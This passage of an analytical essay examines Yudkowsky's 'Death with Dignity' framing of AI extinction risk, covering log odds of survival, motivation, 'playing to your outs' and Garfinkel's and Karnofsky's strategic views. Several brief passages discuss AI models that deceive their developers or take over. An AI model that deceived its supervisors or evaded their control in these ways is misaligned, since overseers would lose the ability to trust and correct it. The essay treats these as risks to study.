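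In other models in this debate, the number of bits a contribution is worth depends on the starting risk. If Amina's work averts 10 microdooms whatever the starting risk, it is worth 16 times as many bits to someone who puts the risk at 99% as to someone who puts it at 20%. Hazem assumed that each doubling of research removes 5% of the remaining risk. That would lower a risk of 20% to 19%, a gain of 0.09 bits, and a risk of 99% to about 94%, a gain of 2.6 bits. The agreement between optimists and pessimists that Christiano describes therefore depends on his view of how research helps. His view seems more plausible than Hazem's when the risk is very high, because few pessimists would accept that one doubling of research could raise the chance of survival from 1% to 6%.

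### Why average log odds are a poor goal

The log odds of survival rise whenever the probability of survival rises, so someone who knows what probability each option would produce will rank her options the same way on either measure. The rankings can differ when she is unsure what probability an option would produce and averages over the possibilities.

A critic in the comments gave an example with two plans. One is certain to give humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. The other is equally likely to give it a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance.

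| | Sure 0.5% | Even lottery between 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of survival | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| Average log odds | −7.64 bits | −8.30 bits |

The lottery gives humanity a better chance of survival but has worse average log odds. Someone who maximised average log odds would even prefer a certain 0.32% chance of survival to the lottery. She would give up about 2,300 microdooms, or 19 million present lives in expectation, to avoid uncertainty about the probability of survival.

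The critic called this incoherent. In the standard theory of rational choice, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the value of a lottery depends only on the possible final outcomes and their probabilities. If the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe, a rational person who prefers survival should choose the plan with the higher overall chance of it, whether that chance is settled in one stage or two. But the number of stages can change her choice if she ranks plans by average log odds. If she takes the log odds of the lottery's overall 0.55% chance, it scores −7.50 bits and beats the sure 0.5%. If she instead takes the log odds for each plan the lottery might pick and averages the two, it scores −8.30 bits and loses.

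She would also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose she thinks humanity's chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and a free test would tell her which. Taking the test would lower her expected log odds by 0.8 bits, although it wouldn't put anyone in greater danger. She might refuse it even if the result would be useful. If learning that the chance is 1% would let her choose a better project and raise it to 1.5%, the test would raise the overall chance of survival from 0.55% to 0.8%. But her expected log odds would still be lower with the test (−8.00 bits) than without it (−7.50 bits).

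Someone who maximises the average log odds of survival will avoid gambles when the probability of survival, *p*, is below 50% and seek them when it is above 50%. This is because the slope of the log odds function, in natural logarithms, is 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is smallest at 50% and grows without limit towards 0% and 100%. The function is therefore concave below 50%, where losing a percentage point lowers the log odds by more than gaining one raises them, and convex above 50%, where the opposite holds. For example, she would prefer equal chances of a 99% or a 99.9% probability of survival to a guaranteed probability of 99.5%, although the gamble's overall probability of survival is only 99.45%.

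Using average log odds also brings back a form of fanaticism, because log odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival, which is 0 bits. One project would certainly raise it to 90%, a gain of 3.17 bits. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 10<sup>1,000</sup>, and otherwise does nothing. Success would add about 3,322 bits, so the second project gains 3.32 bits on average, more than the first. But it raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first.

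The critic also found it unclear which uncertainties the average should cover. Some uncertainty is about chance events, such as a coin toss, and some is about facts that are already settled but unknown, such as whether a proposed method of making AI safe is mathematically sound. Someone who wants to maximise the probability of survival doesn't face this question, because she can combine both kinds of uncertainty into a single probability.

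### The comparison with a gambler's bankroll

Yudkowsky replied that a person with a low chance of success can have good reason to pursue log odds in the short term, just as a gambler can have good reason to stake only part of her money. A gambler who can make many bets shouldn't accept one with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of bankrupting her.

If she stakes everything each time at these odds, her money grows by 2% per bet on average. After 100 bets, the average is about seven times what she started with. But all of that comes from the case in which she wins every bet, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>. In every other case she has nothing left. If she instead maximises the average logarithm of her money, she stakes 2% of it on each bet and never goes bankrupt.

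Repeating the bet doesn't by itself justify this caution. Kaarel, a forum user, points out that someone who wants as much money as possible on average should stake everything every time. If she expects to have *E* before the last bet and wins with probability *p*, staking everything gives her 2*pE* on average, which is the most she can get when *p* is above one half. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier bet in turn. Staking a fraction is better only if additional money is worth less to her the more she has.

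Yudkowsky allows for this in his reply. His argument holds only if she expects more opportunities to improve the log odds, continuing until the gains begin to level off, and doesn't expect opportunities that add a fixed amount of probability. If a later project could add ten percentage points regardless of what had happened before, doubling a 0.1% chance of survival today would hardly matter.

When these conditions hold, a bit gained when survival is very unlikely can be very valuable. If ten projects each double the odds of survival, starting from a chance of 0.1%, the first five raise the chance to only 3.1% and the next five raise it to 50.6%. But the order of the projects is arbitrary. Without any one of them, the final chance would be 33.9%, so each is worth nearly 17 percentage points given the other nine.

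A further, risky project might have a 51% chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 49% chance of making survival impossible. If the ten other projects will go ahead, taking the risk lowers the final chance of survival from 50.6% to 34.3%. If none of them will, it raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.102%. In general, if the chance of survival would be *p* without the risky project, it is 0.51 × 2*p* / (1 + *p*) with it, which is higher only if *p* is below 2%. Maximizing average log odds would rule out the project in every case, because any chance of certain extinction counts as an infinite loss.

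So the comparison supports caution if the probability of survival has a fair chance of rising from near zero. Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to. In his post, he predicts that a handful of projects will add a few bits to the log odds, further bad news will make the situation worse, and everyone will then die.

The critic answered with conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she is sure that ten projects will raise the chance of survival to 50%, she should already put it at 50%. If she puts it at 0.1%, she must think the chance of her estimate ever reaching 50% is at most 1 in 500. She cannot expect her estimate to grow on average, unlike a gambler with favourable bets, who can expect her bankroll to grow.

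This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it. A 0.1% chance of survival can come about in different ways. The chance might be 0.1% however the next few years go, in which case the risky project is worth doing, though it averts only about 19 microdooms. Or there might be a 1 in 500 chance that the situation improves enough to make survival 50% likely, and no chance of survival otherwise. The risky project would then lower the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.068%, because it would do its damage in the only circumstances where humanity could have survived. Yudkowsky's post describes something closer to this second case, in which people survive by being ready for unexpected good news.

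In both cases, the right answer comes from calculating the overall probability of survival. Yudkowsky agrees that this is the long-term aim, but he recommends pursuing log odds in the short term, at least until humanity's chance of survival is no longer very low. The critic accepted that this could be a useful rule of thumb, and compared it to a computer program that solves a puzzle by reducing the number of broken rules, even though only a solution with no broken rules counts. Counting broken rules helps the program make progress by showing which changes help long before it finds a solution, but the program can get stuck if the only way to the solution is to break more rules for a while.

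### A unit of progress or a goal

Another commenter answered the charge of incoherence by arguing that a unit of measurement need not be a measure of value. People measure their wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar is worth the same to them. Bits could likewise measure how far a project moves humanity along the curve without measuring how much that is worth. The paradoxes about lotteries and free tests arise only for someone who tries to maximise the average number of bits.

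Yudkowsky's proposal can be read both ways. He introduces log odds as the units for measuring dignity, but he also tells people to aim for dignity. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* treats dignity as a goal that can take any value between minus and plus infinity, whereas survival either happens or doesn't. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, also takes maximising log odds to be part of the proposal, and accepts it for the sake of argument, objecting only to the mindset. One reader asked whether using the measure would lead to different choices from maxipok, and another answered that it was maxipok for a situation where the chance of success is very low.

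Yudkowsky doesn't treat all bits as equally valuable. He says that he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and that such times matter more because the curve is steeper there. Someone who cared only about bits would have no reason to work harder at those times, unless bits were easier to gain then.

Bits are useful for comparing projects that address the same danger, since people who disagree about the danger may still agree on which project is better. To compare a project with something else, such as buying bed nets, a person has to convert its bits into a probability. For small contributions, the gain in probability is about 0.69 × *p*(1 − *p*) for each bit. A hundredth of a bit is worth about 1,100 microdooms if the chance of survival is 80%, but only about 70 if it is 1%. In expectation, that would save 9 million present lives in the first case and 560,000 in the second,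 so people who agree on a project's bits may still disagree about whether to spend money on it or on bed nets.

Bits are also less useful for comparing work on different dangers, such as pandemics and AI. Ord estimates a 3% risk from engineered pandemics. Suppose AI is the only other danger and the two are independent. A programme that doubles the odds of surviving pandemics raises the probability of surviving them from 97% to 98.5%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI, this adds 0.18 bits to the log odds of surviving both. If it has a 1% chance, the same programme adds only 0.02 bits. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could therefore agree about pandemics and about what Amina's work on them would achieve, but disagree about how many bits it would add.

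## Dignity and hope as motives

Bits may be a poor measure of value, but improving the odds of survival has a practical advantage as a goal over survival itself, because one person has a fair chance of doing it. Yudkowsky thought such a goal could keep people working when they no longer expected humanity to survive.

### Why aim at something smaller than survival

Someone who believes that humanity's chances of survival would be close to zero even if they doubled will find it hard to care about doubling them. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes two typical results. She may lie in bed all day, too depressed to work, or she may take a well-paid job at a technology company and spend the money enjoying herself. Yet she still wants humanity to survive, and some of her options would still help more than others.

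According to the summary, her best option would be to change her psychology so that she works as hard for a tiny chance as for a large one, but people have a poor record of doing this. She could instead persuade herself that something she can do will make survival likely or, as Yudkowsky recommends, change her goal to improving the odds.

A person who changes either her beliefs or her goals risks making choices that serve her original goal less well. The summary treats false beliefs as the greater danger because one false belief leads to others. If she convinces herself that a company's safety plan will work, she may also have to believe that its engineers will have time to carry it out and that its managers will listen to them. Her predictions about AI will get worse, and so will her decisions. If she changes only her goal, her beliefs can stay accurate.

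In his post, Yudkowsky answers an imaginary reader who wants to act as if a clever scheme for saving the world will work, because everyone will die anyway if it doesn't. He replies that people who reason this way go on to assume away each new unpleasant fact for the same reason. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has about a 1 in 400 chance of being the real one.

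He also thinks such people overrate their schemes. In a field this difficult, he would give perhaps a 50% chance to a plan that looked certain to work even to him, and almost no chance to one that looked 40% likely to work. Bad schemes also use up resources that others could have spent preparing for the unforeseen good news that he thinks survival depends on.

He rejects lying to other people for the same reason. An organisation could raise more money by exaggerating how much hope there is, but its supporters would then misunderstand the danger and would have no reason to believe the organisation if it later told them about a real opportunity. He adds that one might at least debate breaking one's ethical rules if that would really save the world, but that it makes no sense to break them for a plan that will fail.

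Yudkowsky illustrates the smaller goal with Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks. Suppose Olah's methods let someone warn a company that its AI may be planning to deceive it, but the managers find reasonable-sounding excuses to go ahead. Everyone still dies, but Yudkowsky considers this more dignified than if nobody had looked. He feels the same about MIRI's unsuccessful research, because if nobody had made a serious attempt, people would have died wondering whether the problem was easy.

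In both examples, the work also makes survival slightly more likely, since the managers might listen or the problem might turn out to be easy. He therefore calls it ridiculous to read him as telling people to accept their deaths, because giving up would not raise the log odds of survival.

### The joke and the serious proposal

A colleague at MIRI wrote the clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, both endorsed. The post's title called "Death with Dignity" MIRI's new strategy, which was a joke partly because a high estimate of the risk is not a strategy, and neither is a way of staying motivated. Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere, and he was only pretending when he said in the answer to the last question that the whole post was a joke. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to share his estimate or his mindset.

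The researchers disagreed about the risk. Five of them had answered a survey about a year earlier, and they put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The others didn't reply, so more of them may have held either view. But the three who gave the lower estimates shouldn't feel the discouragement that Yudkowsky describes. One more bit would raise a 30% chance of survival to 46%, which is a large improvement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, also disputed the premise, arguing that humanity might survive without a very dignified effort.

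Low odds were not new at MIRI either. A newspaper reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose above 10%, then fell again. He kept working throughout, so low odds don't stop everyone. But they may stop many people whom surveys of MIRI staff would miss, because those who gave up would have left.

### What MIRI did next

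In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only prepare for some unknown miracle. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had been pleasantly surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the risk of extinction, rather than by a technical advance. An article by Yudkowsky was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week, and the US Senate majority leader opened a forum in the Senate by asking the guests to estimate the probability of doom.

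MIRI called this "a glimmer of hope" and decided to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

The change fits Yudkowsky's advice well. MIRI warned against both giving up and piling up optimistic assumptions, and it changed course when the news improved. But the change is weak evidence that his mindset works. MIRI said it made the decision because it had lost hope in technical solutions and gained some in public persuasion. An organisation that had stayed hopeful all along could have noticed the same news, perhaps sooner. One MIRI staff member dissented, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run.

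In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. MIRI described the book and its publicity as unlike anything it had tried before. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, other campaigners prefer to sound moderate so that industry and government will keep talking to them, while MIRI is betting that the public is tired of careful wording and might act if somebody stated the case bluntly.

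Yudkowsky and Soares called the book's fourteenth chapter "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* is less optimistic than they are about delaying superintelligence everywhere until it is safe. The book's hopefulness is more consistent than it seems with Yudkowsky's advice to his readers three years earlier, in 2022, not to get their hopes up. He was objecting then to hope that depends on believing something false, whereas in the book he and Soares ask for a particular policy and are frank about what they expect to happen without it.

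### The charge of giving up

A commenter called AI_WAIFU replied to the 2022 post with an obscenity and argued that anyone who says they are trying to help humanity die with dignity has emotionally given up, whatever the odds or the best course of action. AI_WAIFU doubted that they would work nearly as hard for dignity as for what they actually wanted, a volcano lair with catgirls. And if humanity did survive, they wouldn't want to look back on having adopted dignity as their goal.

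Yudkowsky defined dignity so that giving up loses it, but he recommended the idea "especially on an emotional level", and a motive depends on how the words make people feel. If "die with dignity" makes someone want to give up, explaining that "dignity" technically refers to humanity's log odds of survival won't help.

One defender imagined a man who devotes his life to building a time machine because the prize would be immense. He grows less optimistic over the years, but the stakes seem too high for him to quit, so he chooses plans that make sense only if time travel is possible. With a more modest ambition, he could work with the world as it is, and might invent a flying car instead. This is a good argument against clinging to a hopeless plan. But a flying car is worth having even without a time machine, while a slightly better chance of survival is worth having only because we might survive.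 Someone who has stopped hoping for survival may find little consolation in the improvement.

AI_WAIFU also complained that the post contradicted the spirit of the heroes in the community's own fiction, including Harry Potter in Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. Another reader objected that Harry has magic and, more importantly, is fictional. Others replied that Yudkowsky had written him partly to show how a rational hero should behave, so readers could fairly cite the character against the post. One of them suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the estimate of the odds unchanged and might inspire more people.

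### Playing to your outs

Ladish also objects mainly to the words "dying with dignity", which make him think of someone peaceful who has stopped fighting. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, which he says describes the same strategy with a different mindset.

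An out is a card or event that would still let a losing player win. Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, gives the example of a player whose only hope is to draw a card that clears the table of creatures. If she plays normally, she will probably lose even if she draws it. If she plays as though the card is certain to come, she keeps a creature in her hand and protects herself from damage, and she will probably win if she draws it. If the card doesn't come, she loses either way, so planning for it makes sense even if she thinks it is unlikely.

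The publisher's advice also addresses motivation. Most people play worst when a game isn't close, and those who are far behind often lose hope or give up. In one famous professional match, Craig Jones was losing badly and could have delayed his defeat by a few turns by using a spell to destroy his opponent's best creature. He attacked his opponent directly instead, then drew the one card that could deal the last three points of damage.

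Ladish wants to keep hope as a motive in the same way. Thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, and he believes he can do this while accepting that humanity will probably not reach it. Similarly, a good player who is far behind knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for ways to win.

This may differ from the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky warned about, because Ladish distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right if humanity is to survive. Suppose that survival requires a technical discovery, a treaty and a cautious company, and that each has an independent 10% chance. The chance of getting all three is 0.1%. A researcher who doubles the chance of the discovery raises this to 0.2%, a gain of 1,000 microdooms. She can reasonably get on with her part even though the other two will probably fail. But if she starts to believe that the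 treaty and the company are certain, she will think she has raised the chance of survival from 10% to 20%, and will overestimate her contribution a hundredfold.

Several readers thought the comparison with cards was dangerous because a *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One reader recommended imagining somebody screaming this at you until you fully absorbed it.

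For example, suppose a campaigner thinks humanity can survive only if governments sign a particular treaty. There is a 1% chance that they become willing to sign it, and if they do, her preparations raise the chance of survival from 20% to 60%. That adds 0.4 percentage points. But suppose humanity also has a 5% chance of surviving in ways she hasn't thought of, and her campaign makes enough enemies to reduce that chance by a tenth. That takes away 0.5 points, so her campaign does more harm than good. The card player's reasoning fails here because the campaigner was wrong to think everything was lost without the treaty.

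The publisher's advice for players who can't identify their outs shows the same difference. The advice is to complicate the game as much as possible, because a losing player has little to fear from confusion. Someone who followed it with AI could ruin chances she didn't know about.

Another critic imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way. Ladish replied mainly that too few people are trying to produce good plans at all. A leading researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. One reader largely agreed but pointed out that causing great damage is much easier than making AI safe, so a few people with destructive plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but thought people drawn to such plans tend to be bad at carrying them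 out.

The reader has the better argument about extreme plans, where one person can do a lot of harm. Ladish's advice is safer for ordinary research, especially since he tells people who know of no real outs to look for some instead of settling for the closest substitute. Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, somewhat confident that his own framing would help people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general.

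### When the substitute takes over

Aiming at dignity could also go wrong for someone who finds it inspiring, because she might come to value dignity for its own sake and choose it over survival when the two conflict.

Yudkowsky writes about how humanity will look on its tombstone. A brave public warning that everyone ignores would look better there than three months spent persuading one official to return a phone call. If the persuading does more for the odds of survival, it is the more dignified choice by his definition, but a person guided by the ordinary meaning of "dignity" may choose the warning.

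One reader defended using a sense of dignity to choose between plans. When two plans both appear to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can't choose by asking which makes survival more likely, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. In the same way, a programmer who can't find the bugs in her code can start by tidying it up. The reader added that this works only if dignity means acting sanely and caring about the outcome, not avoiding a fuss. The condition is sensible, but it requires people to keep correcting for what the word usually means.

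Another problem is that dignity accumulates. Yudkowsky wrote that he had already earned a lot of it, so he could be a little kind to himself and try less hard. Someone who cares only about survival can't reason like that, because the work she did last year doesn't make this year's work less useful. He also had reasons to slow down that would be good reasons for anyone and didn't depend on how much dignity he had earned. He had partly burned himself out, and he thought that effort achieved more when survival was closer to 50% likely.

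He also promised readers that if they won one point of dignity for humanity, they would win a hundred for themselves. This promise appeals to the wish to make a difference personally, which led Rio and Renzo to choose the safe option and save fewer lives between them. A researcher who wants to be sure of dying with some points may prefer a small, certain success to a risky project with a better expected result.

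In the discussion of the 60-second summary, one participant compared the mindset to that of soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath without persuading themselves that a miracle will save them. That resolve may well keep them fighting, but soldiers who have come to care only about fighting could miss a chance to escape. The summary itself compares the new goal to trying to try, rather than simply trying, and a person can try to try without doing everything she could. She can guard against this by asking from time to time whether she would choose the same project if she were thinking only about survival.

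### Different people, different framings

Some readers did act on the post. One had assumed that experts would deal with the problem. After reading the post and a report on a proposed technical approach, this reader concluded that nobody knew what to do, and set aside four days to see whether they could make progress. They expected the work to remain a hobby because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. Another reader decided for the same reason not to leave the problem to experts, and a third reported making fairly radical changes to their life.

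The first two seem to have responded to the bad news more than to the prospect of a dignified death. Both had thought that other people were handling the problem well and learned that they weren't. Someone who already works on AI safety would learn only that her work is less likely to succeed. So the same post could recruit newcomers and discourage people already in the field.

The post upset some readers. One said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping. Another couldn't understand its popularity, since it seemed unlikely to make them happier or more productive. People who comment on a post are not a random sample of its readers, so we can't tell from these reactions whether the post did more good than harm.

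The colleague who wrote the clarification liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. The colleague thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from becoming unrealistic, and AI_WAIFU from losing motivation. The greater danger varies from person to person, so people should try several framings and keep whichever works.

That is reasonable advice about motivation, since people can usually tell whether they are getting work done. It is less reliable for judgement, because someone who has talked herself into false hope will probably feel motivated and conclude that her framing works. The participant who made the comparison with soldiers overlooked this when claiming that people who find the dignity mindset harmful won't use it.

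One person can also need different framings at different times. The same colleague went through a period of mourning in 2017 and thought it had been important, but didn't want to be in mourning while doing everyday tasks. The colleague thought "playing to your outs" would suit many people better for daily work. Another forum writer, a new parent who doubted that their daughter would reach adolescence, recommended letting grief exist alongside good meals, music and time with family. The unpleasant feelings often faded for a while when the writer stopped fighting them. This resembles the summary's first option, changing one's psychology, and doesn't require false beliefs or a new goal.

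In December 2025, Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, described how he copes himself. He gives three methods:

- He refuses to play the familiar character who goes mad because the world is ending, which he considers bad writing.
- He remembers that the end of the world is not about him.
- He simply decides to stay sane, and avoids telling himself that he will break down under future stress.

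To explain the last of these, he describes a trick for getting up in the morning. He pictures himself getting out of bed in a few seconds and treats the picture as a plan for his body to carry out. He doesn't use it to estimate how likely he is to get up, though it may feel like a prediction. This lets him use an image of success to make himself act without distorting his forecasts, which is close to what Ladish wants from hope.

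He expects almost nobody to be able to copy these methods and tells readers to find their own. His second method is in tension with the hundred personal points he offered in 2022. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the post, said he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk and that it had helped to hear he could choose not to be. Another reader objected that avoiding madness isn't enough. If someone's sense of purpose depends on affecting a world that will outlast her, she won't know what a sane response would be. Dignity in the 2022 sense at least gives her something to do.

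### Experiments on large numbers and lost causes

Psychologists have studied some of the reactions assumed in this debate. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Nearly two thirds of participants wanted more lives saved when more people were in danger, although the grant cost the same and each life was presumably worth as much.

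Participants who cared only about the number of lives would have given the same answer both times, while caring only about the proportion would have moved their answer from 60% of the smaller group to 60% of the larger one, or 174,000 people. Their actual answers fall in between. This suggests that Amina's work may feel less important to her when she thinks of it as saving 82,000 lives out of 8.2 billion than when she thinks only of the 82,000, who would fill a large stadium. Someone who counts bits of dignity also stops comparing her contribution with everything at stake.

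Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, studied how people feel about helping children in need. When participants learned about other children they couldn't help, they expected less of the warm feeling that usually comes from helping, although they could do just as much good as before. People give partly for that feeling, so expecting less of it could make them give less.

This result partly supports each side. Yudkowsky wants people to take satisfaction in what they can achieve instead of dwelling on what they can't, and the experiments suggest that dwelling on what they can't achieve does spoil that satisfaction. But his slogan begins with dying, which reminds people of what they can't prevent. Ladish complained that the dignity mattered little to him compared with the dying.

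In a more recent experiment about AI itself, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make 1,063 people in the United States most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so they saw each theme ten times on average.

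Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They came last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to connect with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They expect that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch the public's attention but that most people will then dismiss it. If they are right, MIRI's strategy of using blunt language will attract readers but won't create a mass movement.

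The test measured which messages people preferred, and nobody had to sign or send anything. A theme can come last in such a comparison and still persuade some people. With only three messages per theme, the wording of each also matters a lot. One unpopular message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Still, existential risk did badly across so many groups that campaigners have good reason to try other themes first.

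### Why this doesn't settle the question for people already at work

None of these experiments compared dignity with another way of presenting the same odds. The 1997 participants judged grants, the 2015 participants thought about children in need, and the 2025 participants chose between different dangers. They reacted to something they had just read, whereas a researcher has to stay motivated for years. No one measured whether hope made people's predictions less accurate, which is half of Yudkowsky's argument.

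The participants also differed from the people Yudkowsky was addressing. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that members of the AI safety community are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they can think about such warnings and still work effectively. A message that drives away most of the public might suit them well, or it might have suited them once but be wearing them down now.

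Researchers could run a direct test by randomly assigning people who already work on existential risk to read about their odds in terms of either dignity or outs, then tracking for several months how much they work, how many quit and how accurate their forecasts are. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect a fifth as large as the normal variation between people, the study would need about 785 participants, or roughly 70% of the 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in Hazem's count. About 126 would be enough to detect an effect half as large as the normal variation, but it would be surprising if a few paragraphs changed months of work that much.

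## A few decisive actions or many small improvements

Someone who thinks survival is unlikely might put all her effort into the few developments that could turn things around, or she might make many small improvements and hope they add up. Which is better depends on how likely survival is and how sure she can be about that.

### Scenarios where action can change the result

In the slides for a talk in London in May 2023, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI contrasts three scenarios. In the bumper scenario, named after the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, humanity will be safe whatever anyone does. In the shipwreck scenario, nobody can prevent a catastrophe. In the tightrope scenario, humanity can avoid one, but only with care. Garfinkel recommends that people who work on these risks mostly plan for the tightrope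 scenario, even if it isn't very probable, because their work makes little difference in the other two.

Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, but gives 10% to a more hopeful view on which the chance is 50%. She is considering a project that would add one bit in either case:

| | Gloomy case | Hopeful case | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 90% | 10% | |
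| Chance of survival | 0.1% → 0.2% | 50% → 66.7% | 5.1% → 6.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.1 | 16.7 | |
| Gain multiplied by credence | 0.09 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| Share of the overall gain | 5% | 95% | |

Although she thinks the hopeful case is unlikely, it supplies 95% of the project's value. A project that helped only in the gloomy case would have to add 4.3 bits, multiplying the odds of survival almost twentyfold, to do as much good as a project that added one bit in the hopeful case. The hopeful case would supply most of the value as long as she gave it more than about a 0.6% chance.

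In *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, a write-up of the talk, Alexander Saeri goes further and advises people to assume they are on the tightrope "regardless of its probability". This advice is too strong. The assumption helps the researcher rank projects that address the same danger, because it focuses her on the cases where they differ most. But if she forgets that it is an assumption, she will think her project adds 16.7 points instead of 1.76, and will overvalue it more than ninefold when she compares it with buying bed nets.

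Like the campaigner who planned only for a treaty, she also has to count any harm in the scenarios she has set aside. If she gives the bumper scenario a 60% probability and the tightrope 10%, a drastic measure that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10 percentage points on the tightrope raises it by only 1 point overall. If the same measure has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the bumper scenario, that lowers the overall chance by 1.2 points.

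People who are sure they are in an emergency can be wrong. Garfinkel's slides quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat in a New York restaurant after the bombing of Hiroshima, thought about how much of the city such a bomb would destroy, and decided that people building new bridges were crazy.

### One convenient assumption after another

Garfinkel's advice seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's warning that people who make one convenient assumption go on to make others, until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He adds that even if there were a good argument for risking everything on one improbable assumption, a person could use it only once in her life. In his experience, people who reason this way don't keep track of how many such assumptions they have made.

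Suppose the researcher in the example above assumes that the hopeful case is true, which has a probability of 10%. She then assumes that the leading companies will share their safety research and that one particular method will work, each of which has a 30% chance. Her plan helps only if all three assumptions are true, which has a probability of 0.9%. Even if the plan then raised the chance of survival from 50% to 100%, it would add only 0.45 percentage points overall. The project that adds one bit whichever view is right adds about four times as much.

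Garfinkel's advice is right when a person makes a broad assumption ("our actions matter") and uses it once, to choose between projects. But Yudkowsky's advice is right if she assumes a specific stroke of luck and builds a plan that is useless without it. He thinks some lucky surprise is much more likely than the particular one she hopes for.

This doesn't rule out research with a low chance of success. One participant in the debate wanted more work on ideas that will probably fail but would help a lot in practice if they succeeded. A researcher can spend years on an idea she believes has a 5% chance of working without assuming anything false.

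### Waiting for a miracle or improving the odds

In 2023, Karnofsky contrasted two attitudes to AI risk. The first is that humanity is doomed without a miracle, so almost nothing matters except buying time for one and supporting the exceptionally brilliant people who might produce it. His own view is that humanity could be doomed even if people's efforts go as well as they could reasonably expect, and could be fine even if those efforts go very badly. He therefore thinks every small improvement helps, including security work, safety standards and a good reputation with regulators and the public.

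Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, even if the field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought most successful human efforts look messy up close, and gave smallpox eradication as an example. Imperfect measures may still help, as when a bed net with holes in it keeps someone from getting malaria.

He considered three objections: AI might become far more capable than its supervisors very quickly, even roughly human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few hostile systems might do enormous damage even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. Still, if each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 22%. That is far from the bottom of the logistic curve, though, and one more bit would raise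 it to 36%.

Karnofsky also suspected that the first attitude appeals to people who would rather do brilliant research than deal with public relations. That may be true of some of them, but they could still be right. A better argument for the first attitude is that impact may be as unequal as in the Pareto model, in which case finding one exceptional person would be worth more than improving the work of many ordinary ones. That could be true whether the risk is 20% or 99%, so it supports looking for such people but not believing that only a miracle can help.

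Small improvements matter even to someone who thinks survival requires a miracle. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a miracle, and that humanity would then have a 20% chance of using it well enough to survive. The overall chance of survival is 0.2%. Ordinary preparation that raises the 20% to 30% adds 0.1 percentage points, as much as raising the chance of the miracle from 1% to 1.5%. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of preparation. People who think survival requires a miracle and people who don't will still choose differently when the preparation is very expensive and useless without the miracle.

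### How Karnofsky's picture has aged

Karnofsky was hopeful partly because the most capable AI models of early 2023 had learned mostly by imitating text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward behaviour they like. He thought this gave a model few opportunities to learn that deceiving its supervisors would be rewarded. He also guessed that developers would start rewarding models for the results of long tasks, which he considered more dangerous.

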